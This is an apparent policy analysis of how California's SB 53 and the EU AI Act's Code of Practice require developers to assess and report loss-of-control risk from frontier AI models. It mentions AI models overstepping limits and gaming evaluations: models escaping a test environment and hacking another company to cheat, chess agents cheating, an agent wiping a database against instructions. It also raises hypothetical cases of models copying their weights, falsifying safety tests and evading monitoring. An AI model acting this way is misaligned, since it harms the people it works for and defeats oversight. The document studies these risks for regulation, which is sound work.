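# Legal mandates to report loss-of-control risk under California SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

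## The two laws and the documents they require

Two laws require the largest AI developers to assess and document the risk that people will lose control of an AI model. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026. The other is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can comply with Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025.

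Companies have begun producing the documents required under both laws. It is not yet clear whether developers will use these documents to state how likely loss of control is or fill them with stock language that could apply to any model.

### Loss of control, capability and propensity

People lose control of a model when they can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. The two laws express this idea in different words. A small example is the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

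Researchers often reserve the term "loss of control" for something larger. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking behaviour in AI models, applies it to situations where humans cannot reliably adjust a system's behaviour through oversight, correction or shutdown, potentially with large-scale harm. A single act of disobedience in a laboratory test does not meet that definition. The Hugging Face break-in falls somewhere between the two, because it began in a controlled setting and ended in someone else's computers.

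The likelihood of such an event depends on a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *SysAdmin* argues that loss of control requires both. The capabilities it lists include deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and AI research. For propensities, it cites an experiment in which researchers told AI agents to beat a chess engine, and agents that were losing cheated by manipulating the game. Cheating at chess takes little skill by current standards, so the experiment showed the agents' tendency to cheat rather than an advanced capability.

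*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensity as how often, and why, AI systems use the capabilities that could undermine control. Frequency matters because developers run their models at enormous scale. If a model tries to get around its monitoring in one task per million and runs ten million tasks a day, it will make about ten attempts a day. Halving its propensity would halve the attempts, even if its capabilities stayed the same. Whether any attempt succeeds depends on the model's skill and the safeguards around it.

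The developer of a weak model can argue from capability alone that the model could not escape, whatever its tendencies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still put current capabilities below the level needed for loss of control, but noted growing evidence for the component capabilities. Each stronger generation of models makes the capability argument harder to sustain. Once it fails, a developer has to show that the model *would not* escape, or that safeguards would stop it. Evidence about a model's tendencies is harder to rely on, since a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test.

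The Code lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. The listed propensities include harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. SB 53 never uses the word "propensity". It requires developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which makes it easier for them to leave out what a capable model is inclined to do.

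### SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all of the law's requirements relevant to assessing loss of control apply only to large developers. They must publish a framework, which is their written procedure for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and must also send the state summaries of the risk from using their models inside the company. Smaller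 frontier developers must publish a much shorter document at release, with basic information such as a contact channel, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to mention risk. Developers of either size must report serious incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Because the threshold is high, a developer could consider some loss of control quite likely and still conclude, correctly under the statute, that the catastrophic risk is small.

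The duty to publish a report on a particular model begins only when the developer deploys it, which under the statute means making it available to outsiders for use. Giving it to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved models under test, had not triggered any duty to disclose.

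The law follows an approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call "trust but verify" in their paper of that name. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to check. The purpose is to produce evidence on which legislators can base later policy, so stock language defeats it even where it breaks no rule. This matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

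SB 53 may well change. By January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide whom the law covers. In an executive order of 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Federal action could also weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. Moses notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others.

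### Article 55 and the Code

The AI Act is binding law across the European Union. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no revenue threshold, though the Code lets smaller companies file less detailed reports.

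As written, the EU rules apply much more broadly than SB 53, but the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* expected it to cover few companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they wrote that they had drafted it assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to raise the threshold or find a better one.

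The obligations on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025 but became enforceable only a year later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), describes the year between as a cooperative grace period. Before August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could not compel developers to improve the documents they sent. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

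The Code binds only those who sign it. The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

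As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on loss of control as the others. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported at the time, and is still not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it either. A company that provides a systemic-risk model must comply with Article 55 even if it has not signed the Code. It must then show its compliance another way, and it does not have to use the Code's forms.

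### The documents

A company that releases a large new model in both California and the EU must usually produce all the documents below. Both laws require a framework, but the frameworks go to different readers.

| Document | Source of the duty | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (California) | SB 53 | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, with permitted redactions |
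| Internal-use summary | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No; exempt from public-records requests |
| Framework (EU) | The Code | The EU AI Office, unredacted | Only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The Code | The EU AI Office, with redactions only for national security | Only a summary, on the same condition |

The framework describes a procedure and applies to all of a developer's frontier models. The transparency report and the Model Report each concern a model that is about to be released to the public. A developer must publish the transparency report by the day of release, and may include it in a longer document such as a system card, the technical description that companies already issue with new models. The developer must send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market,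 although the Code allows a short delay if the developer sends an interim version. The internal-use summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

Some companies also publish a risk report, an extended argument about how much danger their models pose, whether or not a law requires one.

The Model Report probably contains the most detailed account of a model's risks, but outsiders can read only a summary of it, if one exists. Developers describe the risk from models they use internally in the internal-use summary, which outsiders cannot obtain. Outsiders must therefore judge whether the mandates lead to real estimates mostly from frameworks, transparency reports and whatever else companies choose to release. These public documents may be weaker than the confidential ones, or stronger, since companies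 have reasons to polish what the public will read.

### Telling an estimate from boilerplate

A likelihood estimate, in the sense that matters here, is a reasoned statement of how probable a named event is within a stated period. Neither law defines one in these terms. Four tests separate it from text that merely resembles it:

- It names an event and a period. "Loss of control" is too vague to watch for. "A copy of the model runs on servers outside the company's control at some point in the next twelve months" is something that either happens or does not.
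- It gives a probability, or a word whose meaning the document states. "Low" on its own could stand for one chance in ten or one in a million.
- It shows the evidence, in enough detail for a reader to see how the developer got from the test results to the verdict.
- It would have read differently had the evidence differed.

Reports need to define the terms they use to summarize evidence, because readers can easily misread them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing studies on how well they measured the properties that could lead to loss of control, and how far their results would carry over to the real world. Its overall finding was "weak plausibility". The paper explains that this phrase reflects the immaturity of the science of testing and is not a finding of low risk. Without that explanation, most readers would take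 it to mean that the danger is small.

Because the tests concern meaning and reasoning, a verdict in words can pass all of them. For example, a developer might write, "We consider it very unlikely, meaning less than one chance in a hundred, that this model will disable its own monitoring during the next six months of internal use." It might add that reviewers found no attempts in a large sample of logged sessions, that the monitoring caught most of the attempts staff had planted to test it, and that one unexplained attempt would have moved the verdict up a grade. This would be an estimate, whatever its quality. The statement "We put the risk of loss of control at 0.1%" specifies no event or period and gives no evidence, although it looks more rigorous. The company could print it again next year for a far more capable model.

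Of these things, outsiders will find it hardest to establish whether a text would have changed with the evidence, since nobody sees the report that a developer would have written after worse results. As partial substitutes, a developer can commit in advance to the findings that would change its verdict, and readers can compare one company's successive reports for verdicts that stayed the same while the results changed.

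Boilerplate is text that could be moved to another model's or company's report without becoming false. For example, "We take the risk of loss of control seriously and test our models thoroughly before release" would read just as well in a competitor's report. Boilerplate is hard to regulate partly because it can be true. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but a sentence vague enough to be true of every company is unlikely to violate that rule.

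A report can also avoid boilerplate and still contain no estimate of the risk. It may include pages of test results specific to one model, followed by a conclusion of "low risk" that the company would have reached whatever the tests found. Such a report is useful because readers can at least draw their own conclusions from the results, but they can't learn from it how likely the developer thinks loss of control is.

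## What each law counts as loss of control

SB 53 covers a model's escape from control only as a possible cause of mass casualties or enormous damage. The Code defines the risk by people's inability to control the model and sets a much vaguer minimum for the harm that follows. Estimates of "loss of control" risk written for California and for the EU could therefore concern different events.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

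SB 53 never defines loss of control. The nearest it comes is one item in the definition of catastrophic risk, in section 22757.11(c) of the text that AGORA reproduces. Besides exceeding the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, the harm must be one to which the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

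- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The statute does not define "evading." The word suits a model that works around people's attempts to restrain it, but it is a poor fit for one that openly pursues a badly chosen goal. Legislators seem to have had both in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the near-final bill, describes loss of control as models operating harmfully without a human overseer's direct control. In one of its examples, a system learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own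 code into the computer meant for its successor. The second model was evading control in the ordinary sense, but the first was only doing what its scoring rewarded. A court might use these examples to read "evading" broadly, though the word itself suggests a narrower meaning.

The item on crime covers murder, assault, extortion and theft as well as cyberattacks, and it does not require any evasion. It can apply to a model that a criminal sets to work on an extortion scheme and leaves unsupervised, even though the model is doing what its user wants. A model that locks out the operators of a chemical plant and then causes an explosion through poor judgment has evaded control, but perhaps without committing a listed crime. The crime item is also hard to apply because murder and theft depend partly on what the offender intended, and the statute gives no guidance on how to judge a model's intent.

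The single-incident condition probably excludes more than the casualty threshold does. An earlier draft, described in the committee's July 2025 analysis of *SB 53*, set the threshold at 100 people but also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowered the number to 50 and dropped those words. A model that steals $20 million a week for a year would take just over $1 billion. This could have been one course of conduct under the draft, but under the final law a developer can argue that it is 52 incidents, each far too small to count.

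The statute also excludes some risks outright:

- risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model
- risks from lawful activity of the federal government
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute
- loss in the value of shares, which does not count as property damage

The exclusion for public information mainly affects weapons, but the others could matter for loss of control. If a model's escape cut its developer's market value by $50 billion, that loss would not count towards the $1 billion threshold. An escape during a lawful military operation might fall outside the definition altogether.

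California's wording will soon apply in New York and Illinois too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists both states' laws as targeting the same risks as SB 53. Both laws take effect in January 2027, although Illinois's framework requirement starts a year later.

### "Foreseeable and material"

A developer has to judge likelihood before it can know whether it has a catastrophic risk. The statute already sets a minimum size for the harm and requires the risk to be foreseeable, so "material" most naturally means likely enough to matter.

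SB 53 does not set a probability at which a risk becomes material. Suppose a developer estimates a one in a thousand chance of a qualifying disaster over the next year. It could call the risk material because so many people might die, or immaterial because a disaster is unlikely. If it decides the risk is immaterial, it can write that the model poses no catastrophic risk from loss of control, which is correct under its own reading of the statute. Another developer might write the same sentence after estimating the chance at one in ten million, and readers could not tell from the reports that the two estimates differed.

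The July draft would have required developers to disclose some of this reasoning. According to the committee's July analysis, they would have had to describe how, if at all, they excluded models from their safety protocols because the models posed no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law has no such duty. Developers must still publish how they assess dangerous capabilities, but the definition lets them turn an estimate into a yes-or-no classification and publish only the classification.

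### Critical safety incidents

The phrase "loss of control" does appear in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, the kind of event that developers must report to the state after it happens. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury
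- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, only deception can trigger a report before anyone comes to harm. The July draft was much broader, counting any unauthorised removal of the weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception without proof of increased risk. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill was narrowed in an effort to address opponents' concerns.

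SB 53 sets a lower threshold of harm for loss-of-control incidents than for catastrophic risk. If people lose control of a model and it injures one person, the developer must report the incident. The developer did not have to assess the likelihood of that incident beforehand, because one injury is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower provisions, in a separate part of the statute, define an incident slightly more broadly. They count unauthorised access to a model's weights even if it causes only property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees get protection, but does not widen the company's own duty to report.

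### Loss of control in the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) defines loss of control in Appendix 1.4 as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. The definition does not require the model to evade anyone, and it sets no casualty threshold.

The word "reliably" makes the Code's definition broad, because it can cover a model that people are able to direct most of the time. The word "humans" is less clear, because it doesn't specify whose control matters. If thieves steal a model and run it themselves, its developer has lost control of it, but the thieves can still control it. SB 53 specifies control by the developer and the user.

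According to the appendix, these risks may emerge from:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to know that someone is testing it
- self-replication or self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to changes in its goals
- power-seeking
- creating or improving AI models autonomously

The category comes from the AI Act, where *Recital 110* refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This suggests that accidents count as loss of control, just as escapes do. The boat in the racing game would fit this wording.

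Appendix 1.3.2 adds a list of propensities, several of which do not involve resisting people, such as poor reliability, a tendency to hallucinate, conflict with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. A listed propensity is a possible source of risk and does not by itself amount to loss of control. Its effect depends partly on the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight, which the Code lists separately.

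The EU rules also consider likelihood at a later stage than California's law does. The Act defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to identify and analyse. A signatory that considers it extremely unlikely must still do the analysis and reach that view through it. In California, a developer with a similar view can rule out the risk at the start.

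The EU wording also has a gap. Strictly, the risk is the harm that follows when people lose control, and the probability in the Act's definition is the probability of that harm. A signatory could estimate that probability without stating how likely people are to lose control.

The Code's only lower limit on the size of the harm comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the businesses that build on or use a model. Where the appendix is unclear, the Code's recitals refer signatories to this definition and to probability and severity. None of these texts gives a figure for "significant".

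### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, tried to settle how serious an event must be before it deserves the name. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then sorted these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The result was a scale with three degrees:

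- **Deviation:** An AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it easily. The cost stays below about $1.4 billion.
- **Bounded loss of control:** The damage is great, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** The harm is permanent and as severe as it can be, as in human extinction.

Of the 12 scenarios, eight were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that a Deviation should not count as loss of control.

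The scenarios are weak evidence for the $1.4 billion line. The least costly one caused about $30 billion in damage, so any line below that would fit them equally well. Stix and colleagues took their figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. They then adjusted that amount for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and floods. People who write about AI disasters have little reason to describe small ones, so the lack of small scenarios may only reflect what interests them. And because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, their graph cannot distinguish a large loss that ends in a minute from one that nobody can stop.

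The legal argument for excluding Deviations is stronger. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and an event that people can contain cheaply will rarely have a significant impact on the EU market. On this reading, the Code excludes Deviations even though its definition, taken literally, includes them. SB 53 excludes roughly the same events because its $1 billion threshold is close to Apollo's line. However, an incident that injures 60 people and damages little property would also qualify in California.

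Neither law separates Bounded from Strict loss of control. A company could write that loss of control is "very unlikely" and mean a $2 billion accident, human extinction, or both. These events have different causes and presumably very different probabilities, so a useful report would estimate each event's probability separately.

### Four cases

The table shows which event a report's likelihood estimate would have to cover in each of four cases, if the report included one.

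| Case | Event under SB 53 | Event under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights outside the company and nobody comes to harm | An escaped copy contributes to a disaster above the threshold, in one incident | People cannot change or shut down an escaped copy, and large-scale harm follows |
| A model that a company uses internally corrupts its safety research | The corrupted research contributes to a disaster above the threshold, in which a model evades control | People cannot reliably direct the model or its successors, and large-scale harm follows |
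| An agent destroys $10 million of a customer's data against instructions | None at this size | Probably none for one customer, but possibly the same failure across many |
| People gradually hand over decisions they cannot take back | None | No clear event |

A California report has to assess the risk of a qualifying disaster, not the risk that a model copies its weights and escapes. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an escape this year at one in ten, and the chance that an escape leads to a qualifying disaster at one in a thousand. The chance of the disaster is then one in ten thousand, which the developer may well call immaterial, and the public would never learn about the one-in-ten chance of escape. If the escape happened, it would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had used deception and the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A model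 that escaped through an unsecured route without deception would not qualify.

The Code handles this case better. It classes a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report even if no further harm follows. This matters for control because people cannot shut down a copy they cannot reach. The legal basis for requiring a report is less certain for companies that have not signed the Code. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, the products built on models, rather than models. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding.

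Corrupted safety research is a harder case, because the damage may come from a different model. Suppose a company uses a model to test its successor, and the model falsifies the results to make a dangerous successor look safe. SB 53 covers a developer's "use" of a model, including internal use. It refers to both the model the developer uses and the model involved in the incident as "a frontier model", and the wording does not require them to be the same one. A developer would therefore have to consider the whole chain from the falsified tests to the disaster, but would not have to say how likely the falsification was. If the model got the results wrong through incompetence, the case for "evading" control would be weak, though the successor might be equally dangerous.

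Under SB 53, the falsified tests could count as a critical safety incident if they showed materially increased catastrophic risk. They fit the Code's definition of loss of control more directly, since its listed sources include deception and the autonomous improvement of AI models. It is less certain whether the model is covered while it remains inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's scope provision mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The paper argues that most models in operational internal use are covered anyway, because companies build them into working systems and the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts such a system into service.

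Kwon and Casper also find weak points in how SB 53 treats internal use. Developers must describe how they review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the statute does not define that word. Developers also set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. An AI research assistant that its developer retrains every day could become far more capable within two months without any single change meeting those criteria.

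The agent that destroys $10 million of data causes one per cent of SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold. The statute counts intangible property, so the loss falls short only in size. More than 100 customers would have to lose the same amount in a single incident. A developer might have to treat the losses as one incident if a faulty update caused them all on the same afternoon, but probably not if the agent made the same mistake at a different company every few days. Even if these separate failures were almost certain to happen, an assessment of catastrophic risk could leave them out. They would not be critical safety incidents either, unless somebody was injured.

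The Code's wording seems to cover this agent, since its user could not reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues discuss a similar real case, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They class it as a Deviation and argue that the Code was not meant to cover it. They are probably right about a failure that affects one customer. But the same model, with the same flaw, may be working for thousands of others, and a failure that spread among them would be much closer to what the Act means by systemic risk. A signatory should therefore estimate how likely the failure is to occur on a large scale. The loss to a single customer may still be reportable afterwards, because the Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident.

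SB 53 does not cover the gradual handover of decisions to AI models, because people give up control willingly, no model evades them, and there is no single incident. For example, hospitals might let a model allocate beds, then staff, then treatment, until no one remains who could do the work without it. The hospitals could still switch the model off, but patients would die if they did. This could be worse than many disasters above SB 53's threshold, yet a developer could leave it out of every report without being dishonest.

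The Code could more easily cover this case. Its definition depends on whether people have lost an ability, whatever the reason, and elsewhere it lists irreversibility as a characteristic that can contribute to systemic risk. But every source of loss of control it names is a feature of the model, such as deception or power-seeking, while the cause here is mostly people's own choices. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. They also describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to tell when people lost control.

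An estimate needs an event and a date, so a developer would have to substitute something observable. For example, it could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, most hospitals using its model could not run for a week without it. The developer would learn little about this from testing the model, because the answer would depend on how many staff the hospitals kept and whether they ever practised working without the model.

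## What California requires a developer to assess and report

Section 22757.12, the core of SB 53, sets out what a large developer must write about catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong. The developer decides in its framework which assessments to carry out, and later summarises them in its transparency report and internal-use summary. If the framework has no step for estimating likelihood, the later reports need not contain an estimate either.

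### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. Four of them bear most directly on loss of control:

- defining and assessing the thresholds that the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
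- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The other six are standards and best practices, outside assessors, updates to the framework, security for unreleased weights, incident response and internal governance.

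The statute fixes these topics, but developers choose their own thresholds, tests and mitigations. One company could comply by setting its threshold at a model that can copy itself to an outside server in a test, and another by setting it at a model that can also keep itself running there for a month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

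The word "whether" suggests that a developer may answer that it does not. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, likewise argues that nothing in the law stops a company from writing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This probably goes a little too far, because the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page saying that the company has no protocols would hardly fit that definition. But a weak protocol might be enough, such as two managers meeting once a year to discuss whether any model might escape.

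The section comes closest to addressing propensity in its item on circumventing oversight. To assess the risk that a model will get around its monitoring, a developer has to consider whether the model would try and whether anyone would notice. But the framework only has to describe the developer's method for assessing this risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the law as requiring companies to explain why they believe their mitigations are adequate. The statutory text requires less, because a company can describe how it reviews adequacy without defending any particular conclusion.

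A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI objects that a company can therefore drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. That is true, and the statute sets no standard for the justification, but even a poor justification gives readers stated reasons they can dispute.

### The transparency report

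When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which third parties took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

The developer reports the results in its own categories. If its framework sorts models into those above and below a threshold, the developer can simply report that a model is below it. The section does not require the developer to name the tests, give the scores or say how close the model came to the threshold. It encourages but does not require disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", which implies that a report could fall short of best practice and still comply.

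A developer may put all this in a system card. The Assembly committee noted that such documents vary widely in detail and depth, which can create the false impression that some models are safer than others. Allowing developers to use system cards lets that variation continue. A card can also mix required and voluntary material without marking which is which, so if next year's card lacks a section on loss of control, readers may not know whether the company has broken the law or stopped doing something optional.

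Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A statement of likelihood alone would rarely help an attacker, but the evidence behind it might. For example, a developer could reasonably redact which kinds of misbehaviour its monitoring tends to miss, and readers would then be unable to check its reasoning.

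The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed even this arrangement. In comments that the committee reproduces, they argued that the law should exempt confidential information from disclosure instead of making developers justify redactions. In practice a developer may seldom need to redact, because it writes the summaries itself. Leaving a worrying test result out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to justify it, provided that the summary is not misleading.

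### The internal-use summary

The Assembly committee observed that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. SB 53 requires only one regular report on models at that stage. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally.

Because the statute says "any", the developer has to summarize only the assessments it has chosen to make. If its framework provides for one assessment a year, it may have little to report in the other three quarterly filings. The statute also lets it choose another reasonable schedule without Cal OES's agreement.

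SB 53 lists what incident reports must contain but has no such list for internal-use summaries. Cal OES's system for receiving incident reports must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The statute does not expressly authorize the office to write a similar list for the summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to its reporting portal, repeats the statute's sentence on the summaries without adding a template or a list of contents.

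Cal OES must restrict these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public-records requests. The statute lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The annual anonymised report required from January 2027 covers only incidents. Legislators could presumably still ask what the summaries contain, but the law gives them no regular way to find out.

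An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. The committee lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The trade groups still objected, calling the three-month schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the contents.

### The shortest summary that might comply

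Section 22757.12 refers to "the potential for" catastrophic risks and never uses the words "probability" or "likelihood". The only requirement that concerns likelihood is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which says the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

The section also sets no minimum content, even though the Legislature's findings at the start of the act call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent and often insufficient. SB 53 made the reports mandatory but gave developers no common format or scale.

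The following text is invented. It is about the shortest summary of loss-of-control risk that a developer with an undemanding framework could arguably publish in a transparency report:

> We assessed this model for catastrophic risk from loss of control, as our framework requires. The model did not reach our capability threshold. No third party took part in the assessment. Our framework required no other steps.

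Each sentence covers one of the four required items. A court might decide that the first sentence mentions an assessment without summarising it. Naming one of the tests would probably fix that.

The text fails the first three tests for an estimate. "Loss of control" is not an observable event, the text gives no time period, and it offers a classification instead of a probability. It also gives no evidence, so a reader cannot tell what the threshold was or how the developer tested for it.

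The text does slightly better on the fourth test, which is whether it would have read differently if the evidence had been different. If the model had crossed the threshold, the second sentence would have been false. But the developer could use the same words for a model far below the threshold and a successor just below it, even though the difference between them is probably what readers most need to know. The text is also boilerplate, since it would be true of any model that stayed under its own developer's threshold after an equally thin assessment.

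The internal-use version could be even shorter, as in another invented example: "We assessed the risk from internal use of our models this quarter and found no catastrophic risk."

A more ambitious framework would increase what the developer is required to do. If the framework promised outside testing, the developer would have to arrange it and report on it. If it promised an estimate of the likelihood of loss of control, the developer would have to make the estimate and publish a summary of the result. SB 53 therefore requires a likelihood estimate only from a developer that has volunteered to produce one.

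### What companies had promised before the law

Companies volunteered very little of this kind before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after committing to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never addressed, 10% if it barely addressed it, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

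Some of the weakest results concerned risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. SaferAI's example of a good statement is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. It specifies a harm, a probability and a period, as a likelihood estimate must. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and the highest of the 12 scores for defining a tolerance was Meta's 22%.

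The details show how companies came close to the question without answering it:

- OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept.
- xAI set a figure for harm from misuse and none for loss of control.
- Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, explaining that its thresholds there were exploratory.
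- Cohere graded the likelihood of various harms in words, from low to very high, but excluded autonomy and self-replication from its framework.

The study also found that no framework gave probability or severity scores for the scenarios in which a model might cause harm. A company could estimate these without setting a tolerance, which is a limit on risk.

The median score was only 6% for assurance processes, SaferAI's term for measures meant to show that a model will not cause harm even if it can. Developers will need such measures when they can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause harm.

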